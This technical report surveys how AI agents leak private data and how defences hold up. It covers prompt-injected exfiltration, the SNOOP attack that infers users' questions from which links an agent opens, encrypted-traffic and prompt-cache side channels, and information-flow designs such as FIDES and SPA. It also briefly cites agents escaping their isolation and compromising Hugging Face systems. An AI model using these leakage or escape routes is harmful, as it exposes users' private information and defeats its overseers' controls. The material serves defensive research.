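- **Training the model.** SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions in data. An agent using a SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B still leaked in 32.5% of trials. The ordinary model leaked in 21.2%, but the difference is too small to show that the training made matters worse. SecAlign did stop a standard injection in all 20 trials, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the failure.
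- **Searching outgoing data for the secret.** When pages asked GPT-4o to encode the secret, a filter for the exact text reduced leaks only from 56.7% to 50.0%. A filter that could reverse the expected encodings stopped those leaks, but it missed an unexpected one in all 20 trials.
- **Telling the model what not to do.** An instruction not to transmit the secret "in any form" prevented all leaks in 120 trials. Without those three words, 48.8% of attacks succeeded, even though the instruction still listed specific forbidden actions.

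Two defences stopped every reworded attack: restricting the agent to an allowlist of destinations, and dividing it so that the part reading the page never had the secret. Neither depends on recognising the attack or the secret.

Rahman and Kim acknowledge that the allowlist's perfect score needs qualification. They counted a leak only if the secret went to a host other than the trusted one, so an allowlist containing only that host was certain to show zero leaks. Lan and colleagues tested only a plainly forbidden domain. Neither experiment included a permitted host that forwards data, which is the route EchoLeak used.

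### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled resolver | Lookups of names that are not on its list | Direct connections and data sent to permitted services |
| Proxy as the only way out | Direct connections and, if it does the lookups, DNS queries from the sandbox | Permitted services that relay data, and content the proxy cannot read or recognise |
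| Account-bound allowlist | Uploads to an attacker's account on a permitted service | Permitted accounts that outsiders can read, and services that fetch outside addresses |
| Link checks before fetching | Addresses to which the agent has added data | The choice among approved links, and requests from software that skips the check |

A controlled resolver must reject a forbidden name before querying any other server. Allowing exact names is safer than allowing a whole domain, because the domain's owner may let customers run name servers for parts of it. A firewall must also keep the agent from contacting other resolvers directly.

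If every request goes through a proxy that does the DNS lookups, the sandbox needs no DNS access. The proxy must check the requested name against its allowlist before looking it up, or a refused request can still leak data through DNS. It must also check every redirect, since a permitted site may redirect to one that isn't on the list. With encrypted connections, the proxy can often read only the host's name. It can inspect the rest if it decrypts the traffic, but then anyone who compromises the proxy can read that traffic.

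Limiting the allowlist to the company's own accounts would have blocked the SharePoint route in EchoLeak, but not the Teams route, because the Teams service did not require an attacker-owned account. The rule should therefore also limit what the agent may do with a service. If a service offers no way to enforce this from outside, the company must either use a proxy that can parse its requests or remove it from the allowlist.

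Link checks should cover images and previews as well as pages the agent opens. The simplest policy is not to load any address the model has written. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon fixed a similar leak in its assistant Amazon Q by no longer displaying links, but users then lose useful links too. A less restrictive check could accept only complete addresses that the user supplied or that are on a trusted list, so the agent cannot add anything to them. Asking the user to approve each request is less reliable because users typically can't tell whether a supposed connection check is genuine, as Lan and colleagues point out.

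The sandbox for the mail assistant described earlier needs the network only to download software packages. A proxy can provide these from a company-run copy of the package repository, and the sandbox then needs no DNS or other connection. Full access to a public repository would be riskier, because anyone with an account may be able to publish there, and injected code could upload the mailbox as a package.

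The assistant's fetch tool is harder to restrict because its purpose is to read the open web. It makes sense to apply the link check as soon as the assistant has read any mail, even though this will block some useful pages. The program that displays its answers should not load external images. The team should also record outgoing requests at the proxy for the sandbox, on the provider's servers for a hosted fetch tool, and in the browser for the displayed answer.

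## What an agent's choices and traffic reveal

An agent can reveal private information without sending any private text. A link check can confirm that the agent opened an address exactly as it appeared on a page, but the agent still chose that link because of what its user had asked and what it had already read. The pages it opens, and the order, timing and frequency of its visits, can all depend on private context. Whoever runs the website sees the requests and can try to infer that context from them.

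*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called SNOOP that does this systematically. The attacker arranges the options so that the agent's choice among them reveals information. The paper calls these signals behavioural covert channels, but in the terms used here they are closer to side channels, because the agent is only doing its user's task and isn't trying to signal.

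### The attack

The attacker runs a website and records every request it receives. She must also place a link or pop-up to her site on a page that the agent visits. She doesn't know the user's question or the topic of the page that carries her link. She can't see the agent's traffic to other sites, tap the network, or change the agent or its model.

Liang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a research agent why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 for children. The agent splits the question into parts, such as mortality, severity and immune response. While researching immune response, it opens a medical page and follows the attacker's link to further references.

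1. The attacker's site offers one reference on clinical outcomes and another on biological mechanisms. The agent requests the second.
2. The next page divides biological mechanisms into immune response and pathogenesis (how a disease develops). The agent requests the page on immune response.

The attacker now knows what this part of the task is about. The agent used only addresses she wrote, so a filter that searches outgoing requests for secrets finds nothing. She can collect similar paths from other parts of the task and reconstruct the question.

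### Six signals compared

Liang and colleagues tested six signals on the influenza example, including link choice. Each trial had four candidate topics, and exactly one matched what the agent needed at that moment, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Signal | What the attacker reads | Trials with a signal | Correct when there was a signal | Requests per probe | Time per probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
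| Choice | Which of four links the agent opens | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.0 | 6.4 s |
| Binary | Whether a request arrives in each of two rounds | 95.8% | 89.6% | 2.0 | 12.6 s |
| Count | How many times the agent asks for the next item | 90.2% | 73.5% | 3.4 | 15.8 s |
| Sequence | The order in which it opens three resources | 94.1% | 67.9% | 3.0 | 14.2 s |
| Size | How much of a file it downloads | 41.5% | 62.4% | 1.3 | 9.3 s |
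| Timing | How long it waits before continuing | 87.3% | 58.6% | 1.6 | 26.5 s |

The accuracy figures leave out trials in which the agent gave no signal. Over all trials, the attacker would identify the right topic about 93% of the time from choice, 51% from timing and 26% from size. Size is the least accurate because it works only if the agent requests part of a file, and agents often download the whole file.

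An agent's choice becomes a less reliable signal when the attacker tries to learn too much from it at once. Accuracy fell to 50% when the page had 16 distinct topics instead of four. When the topics overlapped, it fell from 62% with four to 13% with 16. For very specific information, four levels deep, a single page succeeded in 14% of cases, compared with 49% when the attacker narrowed the topic one level at a time.

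SNOOP therefore starts with broad subjects and adds finer options only under the one the agent chose. It takes these options from reference vocabularies, such as the medical vocabulary MeSH, and uses a language model to fill gaps. If the agent doesn't respond, SNOOP repeats the page, then goes back to a broader level, then tries another part of the task. It saves its progress so it can continue if the agent returns. Finally, a language model infers a likely question from the recorded choices and combines several questions into a profile of the user.

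### How much SNOOP recovered

Liang and colleagues ran SNOOP against four agents, including OpenAI's Codex, each with three language models. The agents worked on 500 questions from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites and 378 dialogue turns from TREC iKAT, a research collection with 26 user personas. SNOOP needed about six probes per question.

The main score is F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R). Precision is the share of the attacker's recovered concepts that are correct, and recall is the share of the true concepts that she recovered.

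F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, so an attacker can't score well by listing every concept she can think of. An exact match counts as 1, and a slightly broader or narrower concept counts as half. In one example, the attacker matched four of five concepts exactly but had "endocrine disease" instead of "type 2 diabetes", so precision, recall and F1 were all 0.90.

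SNOOP's average F1 was 0.89 for concepts in StackExchange questions, 0.79 for concepts in dialogue turns and 0.80 for facts in user profiles. On StackExchange, it recovered the most from Codex, with an F1 of 0.97. Scores by topic ranged from 0.93 for finance to 0.63 for technology.

Most of this comes from the agents' choices. In a test on Codex with GPT-5.5, F1 fell from about 0.8 to 0.1 when Liang and colleagues replaced each choice with a random one. A language model that knew only the general subject had an F1 of 0.13 or less.

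The question scores cover only cases where the agent followed the link and left a usable path. This happened for 94% of StackExchange questions and 83% of dialogue turns. If the other cases counted as zero, the averages would be about 0.84 and 0.66.

The placement of the link matters more. Liang and colleagues used a local copy of the web, identified the pages agents opened early in preliminary runs, and put the link on 2,600 of them, or about three per task. A real attacker wouldn't have this information. The results are therefore good evidence of what she can learn once an agent reaches her site, but not of how often agents will reach it. An attacker who already controls popular pages could draw agents to her site much more easily.

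The user may not notice the attack. During the attack, Codex with GPT-5.5 covered 87% of the concepts in the accepted answers to StackExchange questions, compared with 93% without it, and the median answer was 1.3 times as long.

No independent replication of this November 2026 study seems to have appeared yet. The nearest support concerns a different observer, an internet provider that can see which domains an agent visits and when. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines agents running on a user's own machine, which visit 70 to 140 domains for one question. By their own measure, Jeong and colleagues recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. From several sessions, they also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. This supports the idea that browsing choices carry private information,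 but it doesn't test SNOOP's way of extracting it.

### Fetching more than the agent needs

Liang and colleagues first tried four existing defences. Spotlighting marks fetched text as untrusted, Firewalls filters the data entering and leaving tools, Task Shield checks that each tool call serves the user's task, and Fides tracks labels for secrecy and trustworthiness. None lowered F1 by more than 0.03. (The abstract gives "less than 0.03", but several scores fell by exactly that much.) These defences mostly allowed the agent to open a relevant reference, because doing so serves the task and the request contains no private text.

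The study did not include an allowlist of destinations. An allowlist would stop SNOOP as long as the attacker's site wasn't on it, but an agent that researches the open web can't work from a short list.

For such agents, Liang and colleagues propose Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval (SOR), which separates what the agent downloads from what it wants:

1. When the agent opens an outside page, the retrieval software downloads the resources linked from it under a fixed budget, whatever the user asked.
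2. The agent chooses among the local copies, so its choice produces no outside request.
3. If the agent needs something that isn't stored locally, the software mixes that request with randomly selected ones and sends them in random order.

SOR reduced F1 to 0.39 for both StackExchange questions and user profiles. For the questions, precision fell from 0.87 to 0.29, but recall hardly changed, at 0.91. The attacker's list still contained nearly all the true concepts, along with more than twice as many wrong ones. That gives the user some deniability, which may be enough for information about a hobby but not about a medical diagnosis.

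An attacker who observes many sessions might do better by looking for subjects that recur. A user with a chronic illness will keep returning to the same subject, while the randomly selected pages will vary. Liang and colleagues report no test against an attacker who adapts to SOR in this way.

The main drawback is the extra downloads. The number of pages fetched rose from 6.5 to 27.9 per StackExchange question and from 5.9 to 26.4 per dialogue turn. The download step needs no language model, but the agents still used 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) and took about 1.3 times as long. Fetching every link can also trigger actions, such as cancelling a subscription, so the software would need to leave out links that do this.

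### What encrypted traffic reveals

The attacker in SNOOP reads requests that arrive at her own site. An internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network usually sees only encrypted traffic, but encryption leaves the size and timing of each message visible. Chatbots typically send each token of an answer as the model produces it. Each encrypted message is as long as its contents plus a constant, so the message sizes reveal the length of each token in order.

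McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether message sizes and times were enough to identify the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 models 100 wordings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each 100 times, along with about 11,700 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the message sizes and times, and held out a fifth of the wordings for testing.

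Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Scores were 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well an observer could do if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that the observer could find at least 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. This is their weakest result, because 11,700 unrelated questions are too few to reliably measure a very low false-alarm rate, and even a rate of one in 10,000 would reduce precision at 20% recall to about 17%. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a post about the same research, also cautions that the precision figures are projections limited by the amount and variety of the data.

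The researchers notified the providers in June 2025, and several made changes:

- OpenAI added a field of random length to each piece of a streamed answer in August, and Microsoft did the same for models on its Azure service by October.
- Mistral added a parameter with a similar effect in September.
- xAI deployed protections in August.
- Some other providers declined to act or didn't respond.

Padding reduced the score for GPT-4o mini on Azure from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft, judging its own service, considers the remaining risk no longer practical. The lower score still shows a clear signal in a test where target questions are common, though finding a rare topic is much harder.

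Two other defences gave similar results for GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's service. Sending tokens in batches of five lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding dummy messages lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically produced two to three times as much traffic. Batching was more effective for most other models.

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots because they call tools. An agent that creates an image, for example, may send a short description, pause, and then send a large burst of data. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, a classifier that recognises such patterns in the encrypted traffic between a user and a hosted agent. AgentPrint counts the packets and bytes in successive time slices.

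AgentPrint identified which of 50 agents a person was using with an F1 of 0.866. Zhang and colleagues then used the mix of agents a person used to guess their occupation from 12 broad categories. The right category was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are more useful, and for 58.9% across all occupations. For 49 real participants, whose occupations were guessed from the agents they preferred to use, the figure was 69.1%. If the categories were equally common, three random guesses would succeed 25% of the time.

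These results may not carry over to other tasks. When Liang and colleagues adapted AgentPrint to their own data, it picked the right category for 43% of StackExchange questions and 16% of dialogues. They point out that adapting a method this way may weaken it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest dummy packets, batching and traffic shaping as countermeasures, but leave a full evaluation to later work. The padding that providers added after Whisper Leak probably won't help much here, because a few random characters per token can't disguise an image download or a long pause.

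### Shared prompt caches

Another customer of the same provider can learn something about other customers' prompts from response times, without access to anyone's network. Providers may cache the intermediate results of processing a prompt so that the model can start answering sooner when a later prompt begins with the same text. If customers share this cache, a fast response suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

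Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a long prompt of random letters. A second account then sent either a prompt with the same beginning or an unrelated one, and the researchers compared 250 response times for each kind of prompt.

Tests detected caching at eight providers, and seven of these, including OpenAI, shared at least one cache among all customers. At OpenAI, this affected a model that converts text into numbers for search, while the chat model shared its cache only within a customer's organisation. Average precision in distinguishing cached from uncached prompts was mostly around 0.8.

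An attacker can use this to check a guess about a long prompt, but Gu and colleagues could not extract an unknown one. She would have to find the text token by token, and a single wrong token prevents any later match. She also can't just repeat a measurement to improve its accuracy, because her own test may put the guess in the cache. A known template with a few blanks would be an easier target.

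A shared cache could in principle also serve as a covert channel. A compromised component that can only call the model could send an agreed prompt to signal 1 or withhold it to signal 0. An outsider could then send the same prompt and infer the bit from how quickly the response arrives.

After Gu and colleagues reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. Giving each user a separate cache closes the leak between users and keeps much of the speed advantage. Sharing within an organisation still lets one employee test guesses about another's prompts, so a company may want separate organisations for staff who handle sensitive data. The audit is two years old, so a reviewer should check the provider's current rules. A reviewer could also repeat the test, which cost less than $10 per run at 2024 prices.

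### Comparison with process metadata

Process metadata differs from these signals mainly in who can observe it. Normally only programs on the same machine can see process metadata, whereas an agent's requests and traffic leave the machine by design.

| What leaks | Who can observe it | Main source of error | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process metadata, such as memory sizes | Programs on the same machine | Other activity, and variation between runs | Hide the data or use separate machines |
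| Links the agent opens | The owner of a site it visits | Options that fit the task equally well | An allowlist or SOR |
| Domains a local agent visits | The user's network or internet provider | Missing domains and unrelated traffic | Decoy searches or fewer distinct sites |
| Sizes and times of encrypted messages | Anyone on the path between user and provider | Varying answers and network delays | Padding, batching or dummy messages |
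| Response times with a shared cache | Other customers of the provider | Network delay and server load | Separate caches |

Noise affects timing more than choice because a delay changes when a request arrives but not its address. A request for the page on immune response that arrives two seconds late is still a request for that page, but an attacker who reads the waiting time may mistake the extra two seconds for a different answer. The model's running time, the load on its servers and the network all add to the delay she measures. Choice is unreliable mainly when the options are ambiguous, and she can reduce that problem by writing clearer ones.

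Whisper Leak shows a similar difference between message sizes and times. For Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100.0% with only sizes and 64.3% with only times, since the network delays messages without changing their contents. Timing was the better signal for Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.4% against 78.5%), perhaps because Google sends about 18 tokens at once, which hides each token's length.

An attacker can often average out timing noise by measuring repeatedly, as Zhang and Wang did with multiple recordings of a password. An agent usually does a task once, so the attacker in SNOOP has few chances to repeat a measurement.

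Which defense works also depends on who is observing. Padding hides message sizes from an internet provider, but a website's owner receives the request in readable form and can still see which links the agent chooses. SOR protects against the website's owner but doesn't hide the sizes of the messages that carry the agent's answer to the user.

The link check already stops the mail assistant described earlier from reaching SNOOP's site, if it allows only trusted addresses once the assistant has read any mail. Someone on the user's network may still be able to infer the topic of the assistant's answers. The team can choose a provider that pads streamed answers, or turn streaming off and make the user wait for the whole answer. Turning streaming off hides the sequence of message sizes, but an observer can still estimate the answer's total length.

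## Agent designs that separate privileges, and what each leaves open

Link checks and padding limit what leaks from an agent that has read hostile text. A designer can also divide the agent so that a model that has read such text no longer controls what the agent does next. This too is privilege separation, but nobody can write the monitor's list of valid requests until the user sets a task.

### Planning before reading

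In a plan-first agent, a model writes that list for each task. The model is given the user's request and the available tools, and it writes a complete plan before the agent fetches any outside content. An ordinary program then carries out the plan. The planner and this program serve as the monitor, and whatever handles outside content during execution, such as a tool or a second model, is the worker. Hostile text cannot add a step because tool results never go back to the planner.

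The planner in *SPA* uses a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, give text to a quarantined model, display something, branch, and loop. A checker examines the plan before anything runs, and the program that executes it cannot add, remove or reorder steps. If the checker rejects the plan, the request fails with no second attempt, because the planner might otherwise keep adjusting an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it.

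The design cannot handle tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data independent if the same tool calls and final answer would solve it whatever the data contain. Forwarding the three newest emails to a colleague is data independent, but completing today's items in a to-do app is not, because the items determine which tools the agent needs. A plan can branch on cases the planner foresees, but it cannot include steps that appear only in the data.

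A fixed plan still lets an attacker supply the values that pass through it, such as the account number on an invoice.

*SPA* has an optional mode, based on an earlier design called ACE, that is meant to keep hostile tool descriptions away from the planner. A model first works out what tools the task needs from the user's request alone, and the system matches these to installed tools after planning. In tests, about three quarters of the runs in this mode failed because the system could not make the match.

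### A planner beside a quarantined model

Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. It lets the planner keep working after a tool has returned untrusted text, but the planner sees only a name for that text. For example, a user might ask for a summary of three emails as a Slack message:

1. The planner calls the mail tool. The surrounding program stores the emails in a variable and tells the planner only the variable's name.
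2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. The program stores the summary in another variable.
3. The planner calls the message tool with the name of the summary, and the program fills in the text.

The planner and the surrounding program act as the monitor, and the quarantined model acts as the worker. The model has even less power than OpenSSH's worker because it cannot request anything, but it can still return false output. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes it return an empty summary, which the message tool would then send.

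A planner that sees only names cannot do a task that requires reading the text to decide what to do next. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), Willison's original version therefore let the planner see restricted outputs, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories. CaMeL, a later design, is stricter and does not let the plan depend on tool results.

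How much this limits an agent depends on its tasks. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tools. They found that 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks were data dependent, compared with more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

### Labels and checks in FIDES

Neither design by itself controls which values reach which tool. Information-flow control does this by labeling data for secrecy and trustworthiness and checking the labels before each action. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, combines information-flow control with the dual-model pattern.

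Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label can be simply public or secret, or it can list the people who may read the data. When the system combines data, it computes the join of their labels, which keeps the restrictions of both. Suppose Ben, Carla and Dev may read a trusted budget, while Ana, Ben and Carla may read an untrusted invoice. Anything derived from both is untrusted, and only Ben and Carla may read it:

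(T, {Ben, Carla, Dev}) ⊔ (U, {Ana, Ben, Carla}) = (U, {Ben, Carla})

Any part of a language model's input can affect its reply, so FIDES labels each reply with the join of all the labels in the model's context. One untrusted email in the context would therefore make every later decision untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES hides a tool result from the model in a variable if the result's label is more restrictive than the context's label, and leaves other results visible.

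The planner can get information from a variable in two ways. It can inspect the contents, which adds their label to its context, or it can ask the quarantined model a question about them and specify the type of answer, such as yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text. The answer's label includes the type because a yes-or-no answer can carry far less information than free text.

Before each tool call, a program checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

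- **Consequential actions.** The call and its arguments must be trusted.
- **Confidentiality.** If R is the set of people who will receive the data and S is the set of people allowed to read it, every member of R must belong to S (R ⊆ S).

An administrator can adapt the rules to each tool. For example, a policy for messages could require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the body. In their tests, Costa and colleagues required trust only in the decision to call a tool. They allowed an email or message if that decision was trusted or if the recipients were already entitled to the information. A hijacked planner could therefore still write to those recipients, but it could not include an untrusted link.

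In FIDES, the monitor is the program that stores variables and checks calls. The quarantined model is always a worker, and the planner becomes one when it inspects untrusted text, because its later requests are then untrusted too. FIDES does not support tasks that require a consequential action based on instructions in untrusted data, such as paying a bill by following instructions in an attached file.

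### Results in AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested an attack in which hostile text names the tools the agent should call. They counted 152 successes against a GPT-4o agent with no defence. With FIDES's variables but no policy checks, the attack succeeded 21 times, because the planner could still inspect hostile text and follow its instructions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack.

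AgentDojo's scoring still recorded three successes. Costa and colleagues excluded cases in which the policy had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack changed only the text of an answer. The last exclusion matters to users because an attacker who changes only the text can still make an assistant recommend a particular hotel.

Costa and colleagues also gave the defence an advantage by labelling a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but an administrator has to label data without knowing where attacks will come from.

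The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and o1 since the study appeared in 2025. The averages give each environment equal weight.

| Agent | Model | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Labels and policy, no variables | GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
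| FIDES with policy | GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| No defence | o1 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| Labels and policy, no variables | o1 | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| FIDES with policy | o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Variables make information-flow control more useful, but an agent under that control still completes many fewer tasks. With o1, FIDES completed 77.6% of tasks when the policy checks were off. Handling variables lowered the completion rate by about 6 percentage points, and the checks lowered it by another 17. With GPT-4o, variables lowered it by 24 points and the checks by 11. A better model makes fewer mistakes with variables, but it cannot complete a task that the policy forbids.

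### A yes-or-no answer that others can see

Suppose a user tells the mail assistant to look up recovery times on a health website if the hospital has written about an operation. The website's owner can see whether a request arrives. In FIDES, the quarantined model reads the mail and answers yes or no. When the planner inspects the answer, its context takes on the mail's label, which names only the user as a reader. If the answer is yes, the planner writes the website's address and requests the page. The address carries the context's label, so the program blocks the request because the website's owner is not an allowed reader. If the answer is no, the planner requests nothing, so the owner sees no request in either case.

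Declassification, which lowers the secrecy of data, can let the request through. If the policy exempts yes-or-no answers because they carry so little information, the owner learns one bit about the user's mail. The exemption can also let an outsider control the action, since anyone who can email the user may be able to influence the answer.

The request can also go through without declassification. Suppose the assistant found the address in an earlier web search and stored it in a variable labeled public. The planner can use that variable after it has seen the answer, and the label doesn't change. The confidentiality rule checks only the label of the data being sent, so it allows the request even though the decision to send it depended on private mail.

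This second leak is consistent with FIDES's formal guarantee, explicit secrecy. Let d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> be two states of the tools' data that differ only in what is secret, written d<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> d<sub>2</sub>, and let g be the combined effect of the steps in one run. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>L</sub> g(d<sub>2</sub>)

Replaying the same steps with different secrets must produce the same public result. Copying an email into a web address breaks this rule, but requesting a fixed public address doesn't, because the request is the same whatever the mailbox contains.

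Noninterference is stronger because it also covers the choice of steps. If run(d) is the result when the agent starts from d and chooses its own steps, noninterference requires run(d<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>L</sub> run(d<sub>2</sub>). The health website example violates this because one mailbox leads to a request and another does not. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible call after a call that might read secrets.

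FIDES can also enforce safety properties, which are rules that forbid certain sequences of actions. A program can enforce such a rule by refusing the action that would complete the sequence. Neither guarantee covers timing or the size of network messages.

*SPA* comes closer to noninterference by labelling decisions as well as data. Every step inside a branch inherits the label of the branch's condition, so if a plan contacts a public website only when the mailbox contains a certain letter, the checker would reject it. A smaller leak remains, because *SPA* ends the whole request when a step fails. If a later step would have contacted a public website, the lack of contact can reveal that an earlier step on private data failed.

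*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) instead tries to detect when untrusted text has influenced a decision. Before each sensitive tool call, it asks a model whether the agent would still make the call if neutral text replaced the untrusted source. This adds one model call per check, and the only measure of confidence in the answer is the model's own estimate. The method replaces one source at a time, so it could miss an instruction that appears in two emails, because the remaining copy would be enough to cause the call.

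A designer who allows declassification should also limit how often it happens. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so FIDES's labels do not show how many answers went into a decision. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million cases. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that declassification makes exceptions explicit and auditable, while quantitative information-flow control measures how much they reveal. The AgentDojo results are not evidence that the exemption is safe, because the version of FIDES tested did not enforce answer types.

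### Does SNOOP break the guarantee?

SNOOP, which infers a user's question from the links an agent opens, worked almost as well when the agent used FIDES as when it didn't. With FIDES, the share of StackExchange questions that gave the attacker a usable path was only 2 percentage points lower, and the share of dialogue turns that did so was 6 points lower.

By default, FIDES treats user messages as public, so a leaked question would not violate its policy. Liang and colleagues instead labelled the user's questions and private context as confidential and checked outgoing actions against those labels. With these labels, a strict confidentiality rule should have blocked any web address that the model wrote itself, because the confidential question was in the model's context.

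The attacker nevertheless received requests for most questions, so the configuration must have been more permissive. Liang and colleagues do not specify the policy for web requests. It may have allowed any request from a trusted context, as Costa and colleagues' policy for email does, or checked only the label of the address, which the attacker had written.

In either case, the attack falls outside the guarantee. The addresses contain nothing from the user's question, so explicit secrecy holds. The information leaks through the agent's choice of address, which only noninterference covers. But FIDES's guarantee is too weak for someone who needs to keep a medical question private. Labelling the question confidential and enforcing the strict rule would protect it, but the agent could then no longer research it on the open web.

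### Results that outlast a request

An agent that remembers earlier results can reintroduce an attack that its design blocked. *SPA* gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay it. If the planner reads the saved details on Tuesday, it also reads any instructions hidden in them.

*SPA* stores each result with its labels and shows later planners only a description of the data's format, what it represents, and which request produced it. The earlier planner wrote the explanatory parts of this description without seeing the data. A plan that retrieves the result also retrieves its original labels, so the invoice is still untrusted on Tuesday and cannot supply the account number for a payment that requires trusted data.

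In AgentDojo tests with GPT-5.4 nano, planning first without information-flow control stopped all but four of 949 attacks. Those four were all in a banking task that requires the agent to act on a file. Adding information-flow control stopped them but reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. When the tasks were split into several requests, adding it reduced completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. AgentDojo counted two attacks in the split tasks as successful, even though *SPA* had rejected both plans.

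*SPA* acknowledges that the attack was a weak test of memory. Letting later planners read the stored values raised the success rate only from 0.3% to 0.6%, probably because few of the injected instructions were written to take effect later, as a test of persistence requires.

### Planning to need fewer approvals

Completion rates can make information-flow control look worse than it is. Kolluri and colleagues point out that many agents without it ask a person to approve every consequential action, yet evaluations ignore those approvals when counting completed tasks. They propose measuring how many times a person has to intervene and how many tasks an agent completes with at most k interventions.

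The agent Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the planner the labels and policies that apply, so the planner can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, or mark it as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any intervention, and reduced the number of interventions by a factor of up to 1.9.

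These figures assume that no attack is under way and that the user approves every request. Endorsement is riskier when the email is hostile, because a user who overlooks an eleventh task marks it as trusted too, and the agent will carry it out without asking again. Endorsement therefore suits short texts that the user can read in full. Prudentia has no similar option for declassification. Kolluri and colleagues think the decision to release private data depends too much on the situation, so the user should approve each such call separately.

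### Why the model's own resistance still matters

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security outside it, because persistent attackers have repeatedly defeated defences built into models. But it accepts that a robust model reduces the burden on the other defences.

Even with FIDES, it helps if the models themselves resist prompt injection. FIDES does not stop an attacker from distorting a summary, a recommendation, or a yes-or-no answer that the policy allows to trigger an action, so the user depends on the quarantined model to resist. A resistant planner also makes fewer malicious requests that a person might approve by mistake. Even a simple measure can help. In Costa and colleagues' tests, having the model discard unneeded tools before starting reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20. An attacker who adapts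 to such a defence would probably do better.

The designs also depend on the planner behaving well when nobody has attacked it. FIDES's integrity label records where the planner's information came from, so a harmful plan based entirely on trusted text can pass the check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents got around their isolation during internal evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Those agents were running with reduced model-level safeguards. The incident is a reason to keep such safeguards even when a sandbox is in place, though it doesn't prove that full safeguards would have prevented the attack.

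For the mail assistant, it makes sense to keep messages in variables and have a quarantined model, chosen for its resistance to injection, write the summaries. The policy for web requests should check the label of the decision as well as the address, with no exemption for yes-or-no answers. The assistant will then refuse to look up recovery times when a hospital's letter prompts the lookup, but the user can still ask for them directly.

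## How to measure a remaining channel and decide whether it is acceptable

Even under a strict policy, an outsider may be able to see that the mail assistant made a web request, and when. To decide whether to accept such a channel, the reviewer has to estimate how much information it can carry and how much an attacker needs.

### Capacity

Channel capacity is the greatest average amount of information that a channel can carry reliably, in bits per use or bits per second. If a compromised component can choose among N outcomes, and an outsider always sees which one it chose, the capacity per use is

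C = log<sub>2</sub> N

Doubling the number of outcomes therefore adds one bit.

Most channels are noisy. Suppose there are k equally likely outcomes, the receiver misreads them at a rate e, and her errors fall evenly on the other k − 1 outcomes. Then

C = log<sub>2</sub> k − H(e) − e log<sub>2</sub>(k − 1)

where H(e) = −e log<sub>2</sub> e − (1 − e) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − e). H is called binary entropy, and here it measures the receiver's uncertainty about whether a reading is right. The last term is her uncertainty about the true outcome when the reading is wrong. With four outcomes and pure guessing, e is 0.75 and the capacity is zero.

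Evenly spread errors are the best case for the defender. If the receiver nearly always mistakes one particular outcome for another, she can learn something even from wrong readings, and the channel carries more information than the formula gives.

### Three worked cases

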